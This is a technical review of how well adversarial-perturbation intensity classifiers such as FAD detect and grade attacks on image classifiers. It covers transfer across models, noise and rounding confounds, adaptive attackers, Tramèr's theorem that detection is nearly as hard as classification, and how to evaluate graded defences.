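FAD may have missed some Carlini–Wagner images because their pattern was unfamiliar or because their perturbations were much fainter than any in its training data. Yang and colleagues list these images at an intensity of 2, and FAD flagged every AutoAttack, FGSM and PGD image of that intensity. If the Carlini–Wagner perturbations also had a norm of 2, the unfamiliar pattern must explain the misses. But the attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, and in Carlini and Wagner's test on Inception v3 the mean norm was only 0.32. Measuring the norm of each image's perturbation and comparing the missed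 images with the detected ones would show which explanation is right.

### Attacks on other models

A method that measures the size of perturbations should give the same result for any two of equal norm, whichever model they were made to fool. Yang and colleagues tested this with attacks on GoogLeNet, another classifier trained on the same ten categories. They published only the share of images that each detector flagged. The figures in brackets are that share minus the detector's false-alarm rate on clean images, to allow for random flagging. The false-alarm rate was 0.37% for FAD, 33.91% for SpectralDefense and 6.88% for SID.

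| AutoAttack on GoogLeNet | FAD | SpectralDefense | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 = 1 | 0.49% (+0.1) | 35.14% (+1.2) | 6.51% (−0.4) |
| L2 = 2 | 2.33% (+2.0) | 37.22% (+3.3) | 7.00% (+0.1) |
| L2 = 8 | 99.75% (+99.4) | 74.69% (+40.8) | 15.23% (+8.4) |

At the lowest budget, FAD flagged four of 814 attacked images and three of 814 clean ones, so it detected essentially no attacks. It had flagged 99.76% of AutoAttack images of the same size when the victim was ResNet-34. Results for FGSM and PGD were similar, with detection rates between 0.37% and 2.58% at the two lower budgets and at least 95.58% at the highest.

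Yang and colleagues conclude that SpectralDefense detects the faint GoogLeNet attacks better than FAD does. But SpectralDefense flagged 35% of the faintest attacks and 34% of the clean images, so its false alarms remove nearly all of that advantage.

For faint perturbations, FAD therefore seems to depend on patterns typical of attacks on its own victim model, as well as on their size. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) confirmed that such patterns exist. They collected attacks on 135 victim models, which differed in architecture, filter size, activation function and the share of weights set to zero, and trained a network that could infer such properties from the adversarial examples alone. When a network is trained on attacks against a single model, every attacked image contains that model's traces, so training does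 not penalize relying on them.

The L2 = 8 result shows that FAD can detect heavy perturbations from an unfamiliar model. It does not show that FAD can grade them, because Yang and colleagues do not report which class FAD assigned to those images. If GoogLeNet's perturbations only partly resemble ResNet-34's, FAD might have labelled many of the images 1 or 2. The full confusion matrix would show whether it did.

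An image segmentation model, which assigns a category to every pixel instead of to the whole picture, was a harder test. Yang and colleagues used FGSM to attack one such model, FCN-ResNet50, on 139 pictures. The original FAD flagged only one of the 139 attacked pictures (0.72%) at each of the three budgets, even though the highest budget allowed an RMS change of up to about 5.3 grey levels.

Those images did contain a detectable signal. A version of FAD trained on attacks against the segmentation model detected 95.68% of them at L2 = 1 and 99.28% at the higher budgets. It also wrongly flagged eight of 139 clean images (5.76%). A system that protects several models would therefore need training images from each model and a new false-alarm test after every retraining.

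*Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports a binary detector that remained stable when the victim model changed, so poor transfer between models is not inevitable. The test used universal perturbations, each a single pattern that fools a model on many images. These may share more features across models than the faint, image-specific perturbations that FAD missed.

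Training on ordinary noise removes the victim's traces altogether, but it did not produce a usable measure of size either. Yang and colleagues added Gaussian noise at three intensities to clean pictures and trained a new version of FAD on the results:

| Test images | L2 = 1 | L2 = 2 | L2 = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 5.37% | 0.73% | 76.59% |
| FGSM | 7.07% | 0.98% | 13.66% |
| PGD | 8.05% | 0.98% | 91.95% |

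The published average accuracy is 30.51%, but that includes 99.76% on clean images. The nine groups of attacked images average 22.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. At a norm of 8, accuracy was 91.95% for PGD and 13.66% for FGSM, so this version's predictions did not depend on perturbation size alone either.

### The L∞ test

Yang and colleagues also tested FAD on L∞ attacks against its original victim model and reported detection rates above 99%. They converted the perturbation size of each group to an L2 norm. The table lists these norms beside the largest values possible for a 224×224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1.

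| Images | Listed L2 norm | Largest possible | FAD | SpectralDefense | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 1/255 | 34.66 | 1.52 | 99.20% | 96.87% | 13.57% |
| FGSM, 2/255 | 39.22 | 3.04 | 100% | 98.63% | 24.93% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 59.77 | 12.17 | 100% | 100% | 44.23% |
| PGD, 1/255 | 32.40 | 1.52 | 99.57% | 96.87% | 19.13% |
| PGD, 2/255 | 36.90 | 3.04 | 100% | 98.70% | 46.90% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 51.89 | 12.17 | 100% | 100% | 91.47% |

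The listed norms are between 4 and 23 times too large, which, as already noted, a different pixel scale cannot explain.

The norms may include a difference that the attack didn't cause. Between budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, the listed norm rises by 4.56 for FGSM and 4.50 for PGD. Extending these increases linearly back to a budget of zero gives norms of about 30 and 28, rather than zero. This could be because Yang and colleagues compared each attacked image with an original that had been processed differently, such as by another resizing method.

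SpectralDefense's results also suggest that something besides the attack had changed these images. It flagged only 47.80% of FGSM images with an L2 norm of 2, and 36.34% of clean ones. Here it flagged 96.87% of FGSM images whose L2 norm cannot exceed 1.52 if the attack is the only change. The two kinds of FGSM perturbation have different shapes, which may explain part of the gap, but an additional change in the images would explain it more easily.

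If only the column of norms is wrong, the test shows that FAD recognises another kind of perturbation made against its original victim. If the images had changed in some other way, FAD may have detected that change instead of the attack. The table includes no clean images processed the same way, so this remains possible. Running the whole procedure with a budget of zero would produce such images. Without them, the L∞ results are weak evidence of transfer. The results also list only detection rates, so they don't show whether FAD can grade the intensity of these perturbations.

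### Separating size from pattern

A few quick tests can show what an intensity classifier responds to. Each keeps the size of the perturbation fixed and changes something else about it. The last two columns give the expected results for a classifier that measures size and for one that recognises the patterns of a single victim model.

| Perturbation added to a clean picture | Measures size | Recognises one model's patterns |
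|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise scaled to the norm of δ | same class as δ | clean |
| δ with its values shuffled among the pixels | same class | clean |
| δ from the same attack on another victim model | same class | clean or a lower class |
| δ taken from another picture, same victim model | same class | probably the same class |

Shuffling is especially useful because it destroys only the arrangement of the perturbation and preserves both the L2 and the L∞ norm, except where values would go below black or above white. Yang and colleagues did not report giving Gaussian noise to the version of FAD trained on AutoAttack. That test would take minutes with existing images and a trained detector.

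Testers should also include perturbation sizes absent from the training data, such as L2 norms of 0.5, 1.4, 4 and 16 for FAD. A good classifier's average label should rise steadily with size, without returning to "clean" between two levels. The norm at which half the images change from one label to the next would show where the boundary between those two classes lies.

The smaller perturbation sizes matter most, because an attack can succeed at those sizes without being detectable. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (2022) found this with a binary detector protecting a network that performs two vision tasks. PGD attacks at strengths up to 4 could do considerable damage undetected, but the detector reliably caught perturbations of strength 8 or more. The paper suggests training the network to be more robust against the smaller perturbations.

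### Ordinary noise, blur and other harmless changes

Cameras, image editors and websites alter images even when no one intends an attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) linked a classifier's vulnerability to attack with its errors on randomly corrupted images. They recommended also testing adversarial defences on sets of such images, for example ImageNet-C. An intensity classifier needs this test too, because it may mistake ordinary corruption for an attack of a particular strength.

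*A Few Large Shifts* shows how badly a detector can do without it. A threshold set for 5% false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 images gave these rates on altered but unattacked ones:

| Change | Original threshold | Threshold reset on images with the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |

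Resetting the threshold restores the intended rate, but a higher threshold normally misses more attacks, and this experiment measured only false alarms. A related experiment on 12 combinations of dataset and model shows the trade-off, using a simpler statistic computed with access to the clean original. The statistic detected 96.12% of attacks when calibrated only on cropped images, but it also flagged 26.61% of mirrored images. When calibrated on cropped, mirrored and noisy images together, it detected 88.41% of attacks and kept false alarms below 6% for all three types.

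The choice of clean pictures also matters. Zhou and colleagues tested their batch detector, USAD, on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of unattacked pictures with the same ten categories as CIFAR-10. Its statistics separated batches of these pictures almost perfectly from batches attacked with PGD at 4/255, but the original threshold could flag the unattacked batches too. They suggest choosing a threshold that flags only 1%, 3% or 5% of those unattacked batches.

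A noise test should use noise of the same size as the attack. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti, 2021) describes a detector meant to distinguish attacks from random noise. A generative network reconstructs the image from the image itself and the category that the classifier predicted. If an attack has made the classifier label a cat as a dog, the network generates something more like a dog, and the reconstruction is poor. Random noise rarely changes the prediction, so the reconstruction stays close to the image.

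The detector was scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen altered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.91 for FGSM at 8/255 and only 0.514 for random noise with the same limit. Part of this gap may arise because the noise was weaker. It was spread evenly between −8 and +8 grey levels, so its RMS change was 8/√3 ≈ 4.6 grey levels, while FGSM changes nearly every value by the full 8.

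The same results include a fairer comparison, between attacks and noise of equal size. On 32×32 colour images, an FGSM attack with an L2 norm of 1 also has an RMS change of about 4.6 grey levels, and its AUC was 0.63. The detector still scored attacks as more suspicious than noise, but the difference was much smaller than in the first comparison.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 96.43% accuracy for a recent binary detector in a test with Gaussian noise. If half the test images were attacked, its precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.96 imply that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the noisy but unattacked images. The benchmark behind this test also contains blur, weather effects, pixelation and JPEG compression. Results in *A Few Large Shifts* differ between types of change, so a good result on Gaussian noise does not guarantee good results on the others.

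A classifier can also have a separate output for ordinary noise. Jain, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning the Chaos*, trained a vision transformer to classify face images as clean, attacked or unintentionally noisy. During training, the network assigns a centre to clean images, each of two attacks and each of two kinds of noise. The loss pulls each group towards its own centre and away from the others. Three further layers then learn the final classes.

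On the CelebA face dataset, after training on FGSM, PGD, Gaussian noise, and salt-and-pepper noise, the three-way classifier gave these results:

| Images | In the training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | yes | 99.52% |
| FGSM | yes | 99.98% |
| PGD | yes | 99.5% |
| Gaussian noise | yes | 91.33% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | yes | 99.63% |
| BIM | no | 99.92% |
| Speckle noise | no | 94.30% |

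The unfamiliar attacks in this test were again close relatives of the familiar ones. On a second dataset, LFW, the researchers trained on FGSM and DeepFool, and accuracy on unseen Carlini–Wagner images was 84.20%. Accuracy on clean images was also lower there, at 91.88%. When they moved a two-way version trained on CelebA to a third dataset, AgeDB, it still detected almost every FGSM and PGD image, but accuracy on ordinary Gaussian noise fell to 79.95%.

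With such an output, an intensity classifier would have to identify the cause of a disturbance as well as estimate its size. Whether the cause matters depends on the purpose. A security team that investigates attacks needs to keep camera noise out of its alerts. A purifier, however, may also help a noisy photograph, so a nonzero label could be useful even if nobody attacked the image. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) applies an adversarial detector to ordinary corruption at several levels of severity to measure how much the corruption harms the classifier.

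### Rounding, compression and resizing

FAD may have detected attacks partly by their fractional pixel values, which disappear when someone saves the image in an ordinary file. Yang and colleagues do not mention rounding, so this flaw in their tests is possible but unproven. Their GoogLeNet results are evidence against it, because they suggest that fractions alone were not enough for FAD to flag an image. If the researchers prepared those images in the same way, the faint attacks on GoogLeNet also contained fractions, yet FAD classified more than 97% of them as clean.

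The problem is well known in research on attacks. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that some papers do not mention whether they rounded their images. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) warned that the perturbations in recent work had become so small that rounding affected them considerably. Rounding can also make an attack fail, so *DMS* (2024) uses the model's gradient to decide which way to round each value. Carlini and Wagner repaired weakened attacks by changing one pixel value at a time, which worked in every case they tried.

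A tester can check for the flaw by adding random values between −0.4 and +0.4 grey levels to clean pictures that contain only whole values, without rounding the result. The L2 norm of this noise is about 0.35 on a 224×224 colour image, well below FAD's lowest training budget. For comparison, the tester can prepare a second set of pictures in which about 5% of the values change by one whole grey level, which gives the same norm. If the classifier flags the first set but not the second, it is probably relying on the fractional values.

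The effect of resizing needs to be tested because systems often shrink pictures before classifying them. Yang and colleagues resized their pictures before attacking them, so no perturbation in FAD's data was resized. An attacker who can only submit a file has to add the perturbation before the system resizes the picture.

The correct label can change along the way. Suppose a system halves an image's width and height by averaging blocks of 2×2 pixels, and the pixel changes are independent. Their RMS size halves, which lowers the label by one class on a scale where each limit is twice the previous one. A classifier that still gives the original label would then be wrong about the image in front of it. The tester should apply the same processing T to the clean and the attacked picture and measure the remaining perturbation as

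δ′ = T(x + δ) − T(x)

The same formula works for JPEG compression. Recording the sizes of both δ and δ′ is useful because δ is the change the attacker made and δ′ is what the classifier could still observe. The tester should also check whether the processed image still fools the victim model. If it doesn't, the image no longer belongs in a test of adversarial examples, but the tester can still use it to check whether the system would process it unnecessarily.

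### Many attacks and budgets at once

Average results can hide an attack that the detector almost always misses. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) propose a stricter test for binary detectors. They attack each picture in several ways with the same norm and budget, and discard the attempts that do not fool the classifier. The detector succeeds on that picture only if it flags every remaining version.

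The attacks in *MEAD* differ in their objectives as well as their search methods. The usual objective raises the loss for the correct category. Another, based on a measure called Gini impurity, tends to move the image to where the classifier is least certain. The choice of objective affects how well a detector called feature squeezing works. This detector compares the classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the image. On CIFAR-10, its average AUC for L1 attacks was 92.8% with the usual objective and 73.5% with the Gini objective.

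Some detectors need attacked images for training, and Granese and colleagues trained these on a single attack, PGD with an L∞ budget of about 8/255. The best detector on CIFAR-10, NSS, uses statistics that are regular in natural images but disturbed by perturbations. Its average AUC under *MEAD* was 71.8%. To catch 95% of the attacks, it would have to flag 66.1% of clean images.

The results for L2 PGD attacks show how strongly this depends on size. The second column gives the class on the RMS-based intensity scale defined earlier, assuming the attack uses its full budget.

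| L2 budget, 32×32 colour | Intensity class | NSS, AUC | Clean images flagged when NSS catches 95% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1 | 48.3% | 94.3% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 53.2% | 91.2% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 63.3% | 82.6% |
| 1 | 4 | 76.4% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 82.6% | 62.3% |

NSS did no better than guessing in the faintest class. An average over all budgets would hide this, and would also depend on how many strong attacks the tester included.

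A tester can adapt *MEAD* to intensity labels by recording, for each picture, the largest error, measured in classes, across all successful attacks of a given size. The tester should group the attacks by measured size instead of budget. Averaging these errors over all pictures gives a worst-case version of the average distance D.

These worst-case scores are comparable only if the number of attacks is the same. If a classifier grades each attack correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it grades every attack correctly for 92% of images when there are four attacks, but for 78% when there are twelve. *MEAD* combines four attacks at each L1 budget and twelve or thirteen at each L∞ budget, so part of the difference in its scores between norms comes from the number of attacks.

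## Attackers who know that intensity is being estimated

An attacker who knows that a system estimates intensity can target both the image classifier's answer and the intensity label. The label determines the defence, so a heavy perturbation labelled "faint" gets light processing, and one labelled "clean" may get none.

The opposite error can also help an attacker, because an image labelled "heavy" goes to the slowest defence. In the earlier example, a system saved time by sending only 5% of its images to a slow diffusion purifier. If an attacker could cause every image to be sent there, the average time per image would rise about twentyfold.

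### FAD's white-box test

Yang and colleagues tested FAD against a white-box attacker, who knows the detector completely, including its weights. They ran PGD directly against FAD in an untargeted version, which accepts any wrong label, and a targeted version, which aims for one label chosen in advance. The table gives FAD's detection accuracy afterwards.

| L2 budget | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
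|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 3.90% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% |

The targeted attack succeeded every time, even at the smallest budget. Yang and colleagues accept that an attacker with full knowledge controls FAD's output.

The 100% in the first row is not evidence of robustness. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, including the one the targeted attack reached, so it should succeed at least as often if it is run well. Its search may have failed. The scoring could also explain the result if any nonzero label counts as a detection. An attack that moves an image from class 1 to class 2 would then count as detected, even though the label is wrong and might lead to the wrong defence.

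The paper does not specify the target class, so the 0% figures are ambiguous. They mean that FAD labelled every image clean if any nonzero label counts as a detection, but if only the exact class counts, some labels may have been wrong by just one level.

This test also attacked FAD alone. To defeat a whole system, an attacker must mislead both the intensity classifier and the image classifier with the same image, and Yang and colleagues report no such joint attack. A joint attack would probably have limited success at the smallest budget, an L2 norm of 1. AutoAttack fooled their ResNet-34 at all three budgets on only about a third of the pictures, so the smallest budget is probably too small to fool it on most of the others, whatever label FAD gives them.

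### Attackers with partial knowledge

Yang and colleagues reply that real attackers usually know only part of the detector, so FAD should do better in practice than in the white-box test. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much better.

In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023) varied how much the attacker knew about a binary detector, which follows how an image's internal representation changes from layer to layer. Both attackers they tested knew the image classifier fully. The first could learn only whether the detector had flagged an image, and turned 6.8% of the detected adversarial images into undetected ones that still fooled the classifier. The second also knew which features the detector used, and succeeded with 14%. Karkar and colleagues conclude that detection falls to about 85% at worst,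 but neither attacker had full knowledge of the detector, so a stronger attack could lower detection further.

Results for detectors of AI-generated images are less reassuring. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an earlier attack by Carlini and Farid on such a detector, using only a substitute model. The attack lowered the detector's AUC from 0.95 to 0.22, well below the 0.5 of random guessing. In *RAID*, attacks made on one detector transferred mainly to others of the same architecture family. Among detectors built on CLIP, the lowest success rate was 77.6%.

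These detectors look for generated content instead of perturbations, so the figures do not apply directly to FAD. But they show that keeping a detector's weights secret may protect it very little. FAD's architecture, training attack and settings are public, so an attacker could build a close substitute. A graded system may also reveal more than a binary one, because its defences take different amounts of time to run and an attacker can infer the label from the delay.

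Knowing nothing about FAD does not ensure detection either, since it missed nearly all the faint attacks made against GoogLeNet.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that noticing that an image has been altered is not much easier than classifying it correctly despite the alteration.

His "detector" is a classifier that can either name a category or reject the image. It is robust on a picture x up to distance ε if it meets two conditions:

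- It accepts x itself and classifies it correctly.
- For every altered image within ε of x, it either rejects the image or classifies it correctly.

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. Given such a detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects. For an incoming image z:

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, return its category.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's category.
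3. If there is no such image, return a random category.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce z. If the detector accepts z, the category is correct, because z is within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search in step 2 must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different image, z′, but its distance from x is at most

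d(x, z′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, z′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector accepts z′, so by the second condition it classifies z′ correctly. The new classifier is therefore right about every image within ε/2 of x.

The exact theorem concerns a detector that makes errors on a share α of unaltered images and is not robust to attacks up to ε on a share β of images. The classifier constructed from it has an error rate of at most α on unaltered images and at most β under attacks up to ε/2. The result holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, including those based on the L2 and L∞ norms.

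The search in step 2 is computationally intractable for a neural network because it requires checking every image in the region, so the theorem does not provide a usable classifier. However, the construction needs no further training data, and Tramèr points out that data seems to limit robust classifiers more than computing power does. A claim of very robust detection therefore deserves as much suspicion as a claim of very robust classification at half the distance.

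He applied this check to 14 published detectors, adding up each one's false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors to get a cautious estimate of β. For 12 of the 14, the published results implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. The results for one CIFAR-10 detector implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

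In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) reported detecting 49% of attacks by fully informed attackers at a false-alarm rate of 20%, where earlier detectors caught none. Misses of 51%, false alarms of 20% and classification errors of about 22% add up to 93%, so only 7% of images are guaranteed to be handled correctly. This is close to the 5% that Tramèr lists for a robust classifier at half the distance.

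### What the theorem means for intensity classes

An intensity classifier is a detector in Tramèr's sense if a system uses it to accept the image classifier's answer for class 0 and reject it for every other class. This is true for any number of other classes, so adding intensity levels does not avoid the problem.

The same argument applies at higher boundaries. If the system uses light processing for every label up to 2, those labels count as accepting the lightly processed answer, and higher labels count as rejecting it. If this arrangement is robust up to ε, it implies a classifier robust up to ε/2.

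A system that purifies suspicious images instead of rejecting them has an even harder task. It assigns every image a category, so it is already a classifier, and to be robust up to ε it must classify robustly at the full distance ε, not half of it.

The theorem still allows a detector to be robust at up to twice the distance that a classifier can reach. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a slow detector robust up to ε. Certified defences, whose accuracy is proven, fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, a classifier reached 39% at 4/255 and a detector 37% at 8/255. The theorem does not cover adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not satisfy the triangle inequality. It also does not limit how well a classifier can grade attacks by people who are not trying to mislead it, which is what most of FAD's tests measured.

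### Images with two possible histories

Another limit applies even without an attacker, because the intensity classifier has no access to the original image. If x and x + δ are both plausible photographs, no method can determine whether x + δ is an untouched photograph or an altered copy of x.

Suppose a camera takes two pictures of a still scene, each with independent noise of 3 grey levels. The pictures differ by √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 grey levels RMS. On the scale defined earlier, the correct label for the second picture is 0 if it came straight from the camera, but 4 if someone made it by changing the pixels of the first. The two files would be identical, so any classifier must treat them identically. If both histories are equally common, no classifier can be right about such files more than half the time.

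More generally, let w₀ and w₁ be the shares of clean and altered images in the traffic, and let p(z) and q(z) be the probability densities of an image z among the clean and the altered ones. The probability that z is clean is

w₀ p(z) / (w₀ p(z) + w₁ q(z))

As an attacker brings q closer to p, this approaches w₀, the share of clean images in the traffic, and the image itself provides less information. Ordinary attacks are far from that point, since FAD's success on them shows that their patterns differ from anything in its clean images.

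The limit matters more for large perturbations, which can turn one genuine picture into another. Tramèr gives an example from MNIST, where one of the 14 detectors faced attacks with an L2 budget of 8.9, more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore replace a 3 with a genuine 8, leaving no sign of tampering.

### Worst-case accuracy

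An average over perturbation sizes suits attackers who don't adapt. For those who do, *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) recommends assuming that the attacker picks the most damaging permitted perturbation for each image. For a complete system F, including the intensity classifier and all the defences, the worst-case accuracy is

W = E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{F(x + δ) = y} ]

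where y is the correct category and 1{…} is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A picture counts as correct only if the system handles every permitted perturbation of it.

The accuracy table from the earlier discussion of defences gives a rough estimate of W. Let J(k) be the set of labels that an attacker can induce with a perturbation of class k, and let d(j) be the defence that label j selects. The estimate is the lowest accuracy over every size and every inducible label:

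min over k, and over j in J(k), of A(d(j), k)

The invented figures used earlier show how sending an image to a weaker treatment can lower accuracy. Strong treatment was right on 65% of faint perturbations and 60% of heavy ones, light treatment on 75% and 30%, and no treatment on 10% and 0%. This example assumes that the attacker can make the intensity classifier output any label. The second column repeats the averages for attackers who ignore the classifier.

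| Policy (invented figures) | Average, unaware attackers | Worst case, any label |
|---|---|---|
| Strong treatment for every image | 66.7% | 60% |
| None if labelled clean, strong otherwise | 70.3% | 0% |
| Matching treatment for each label | 72.1% | 0% |
| Matching treatment, but light if labelled clean | 73.8% | 30% |

The policy with the lowest average accuracy performs best in the worst case. Adding a light route to the first policy raises average accuracy by 7.1 points, but it lets an attacker send heavy perturbations to a defence that handles only 30% of them. If informed attackers with heavy perturbations made up more than about 19% of all traffic, the graded policy would also be less accurate overall.

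Even 30% may be too optimistic, because the attacker can choose a different label for each image. If strong treatment fails on 40% of heavy perturbations and light treatment fails on the other 60%, the attacker can defeat the system on every image.

The estimate could also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that changing the intensity label does not weaken the attack on the image classifier. Maini and colleagues argue that their system, PROTECTOR, forces attackers into a trade-off, because a perturbation that misleads the type classifier is less effective against the specialised model it reaches. They proved this for a simplified task. Intensity classes may help a defender less, because a larger budget still permits every smaller perturbation. Experiments are needed to show whether a similar trade-off exists for perturbation size.

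Diffusion purification with less noise is an example of a weaker route. In *ADBM* (2024), raising DiffPure's noise from 100 to 150 steps increased accuracy under an adaptive attack at 8/255 from 42.16% to 49.02%, but lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%. A system could use 100 steps for images labelled clean and 150 for the rest, to try to get the higher accuracy in each case. An attacker who can induce the "clean" label would face only 100 steps, and accuracy under attack would be no better than 42.16%.

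### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to apply a minimum defence to every class, including class 0. In the invented example, replacing "no treatment" with light treatment raises the worst case from 0% to 30%, but clean images lose some accuracy and the system saves less time. If the minimum is as strong as the strongest route, the intensity label no longer has any effect.

A second remedy is to choose the defence partly at random, so that an attacker who induces a "faint" label cannot be sure of facing the weaker defence. If heavy perturbations labelled "faint" have an equal chance of meeting the light and strong defences, the expected accuracy is (30 + 60) / 2 = 45%, which is better than the 30% from the light defence alone but worse than the 60% from always using the strong one. Repeated attempts reduce the benefit further. If each attempt on a picture has an independent 45% chance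 of a correct answer, the chance of at least one error in three attempts is 1 − 0.45³ ≈ 91%.

Randomness also makes a defence harder to test. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) re-evaluated two purifiers using exact gradients averaged over repeated random runs. DiffPure's accuracy fell from the published 70.64% to 55.96%, and GDMP's from 90.10% to 40.97%.

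A third approach proves that small changes cannot alter the choice of defence. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, start from randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top answer has probability p, the answer is guaranteed within an L2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. More noise can extend the guarantee but makes the picture harder to classify. Their system therefore chooses σ for each image, using a second smoothed network that has its own guaranteed distance. The final guarantee is the smaller of the two, because beyond it either the choice of σ or the answer might change.

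The following table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, the percentage of images that the system classifies correctly with a guarantee that holds up to at least the given distance.

| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Chosen per image | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
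| Chosen per image, classifier retrained | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The retrained version improved on an earlier per-image method at distances from 0.5 to 1.5. However, a fixed σ of 0.5 was better than either per-image version at every distance up to 1.5, and a fixed σ of 1.0 was better at a distance of 2.0. The per-image system is a compromise for a defender who needs some protection at every distance. On CIFAR-10, it took 22.58 seconds to certify an image, compared with 14.07 seconds for standard smoothing.

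This guarantee does not transfer to intensity labels. It requires the choice of defence to stay the same for x and every x + δ within the guaranteed distance, whereas an intensity classifier should label x and x + δ differently. Sun, Mao and Vechev's system avoids this conflict by basing the choice on the content of the picture instead of the size of the attack.

A defence can also be guided by perturbation size without estimating it. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) uses a loss that can penalise rejecting a slightly perturbed image more than rejecting a heavily perturbed one. The size affects only this loss, and whoever runs the attack knows it exactly. On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the total loss under adaptive attacks by at least 7.3%.

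### Testing the whole system

Diffusion purifiers show why an attack has to include every part of a system. Early tests often used a shortcut called BPDA, which computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) compared this shortcut with attacks that followed the full purification process. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 81.45% against the BPDA attack and 46.84% against the full attack.

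*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains the gap. JPEG compression and simple filters change an image so little that the shortcut is nearly correct, while diffusion purifiers change even clean images considerably. A graded system that uses both kinds of defence could therefore get a realistic score on its light route but an inflated one on its strong route, which would make its intensity classifier appear more useful than it is.

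Newer attacks have also moved away from fixed limits on the norm. DiffBreak, introduced in 2025, makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by perceptual similarity. When Wesego used it against two standard diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 in 2026, both fell to 0.0% accuracy, although TARO remained substantially more robust. Intensity estimates that depend on fine detail, such as blind noise estimation, are probably also vulnerable to smooth changes. FAD's published tests include no attack of this kind.

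SSNI has had a more demanding test than most defences that adjust to an estimated intensity, because Sun and colleagues attacked the complete defence.

Researchers now commonly test binary detectors against informed attackers. *GraphRectify* (October 2026) and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) include attacks that take the detector into account. *Learning to Verify* (November 2026) recommends attacking each detector directly, checking that the perturbations stay within their limits, and reporting how often the attacks succeed, so that a defence does not appear strong only because the attack was weak.

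No published evaluation appears to do all this for an intensity classifier together with the defences it selects. Such a test would report how often an attacker can make the classifier assign each intensity label at each measured perturbation size, and how often the system's final answer is then wrong. It should also compare the system with the strongest defence applied to every image, because a graded system that does worse than this under attack has gained its speed or accuracy on clean images by giving up security.
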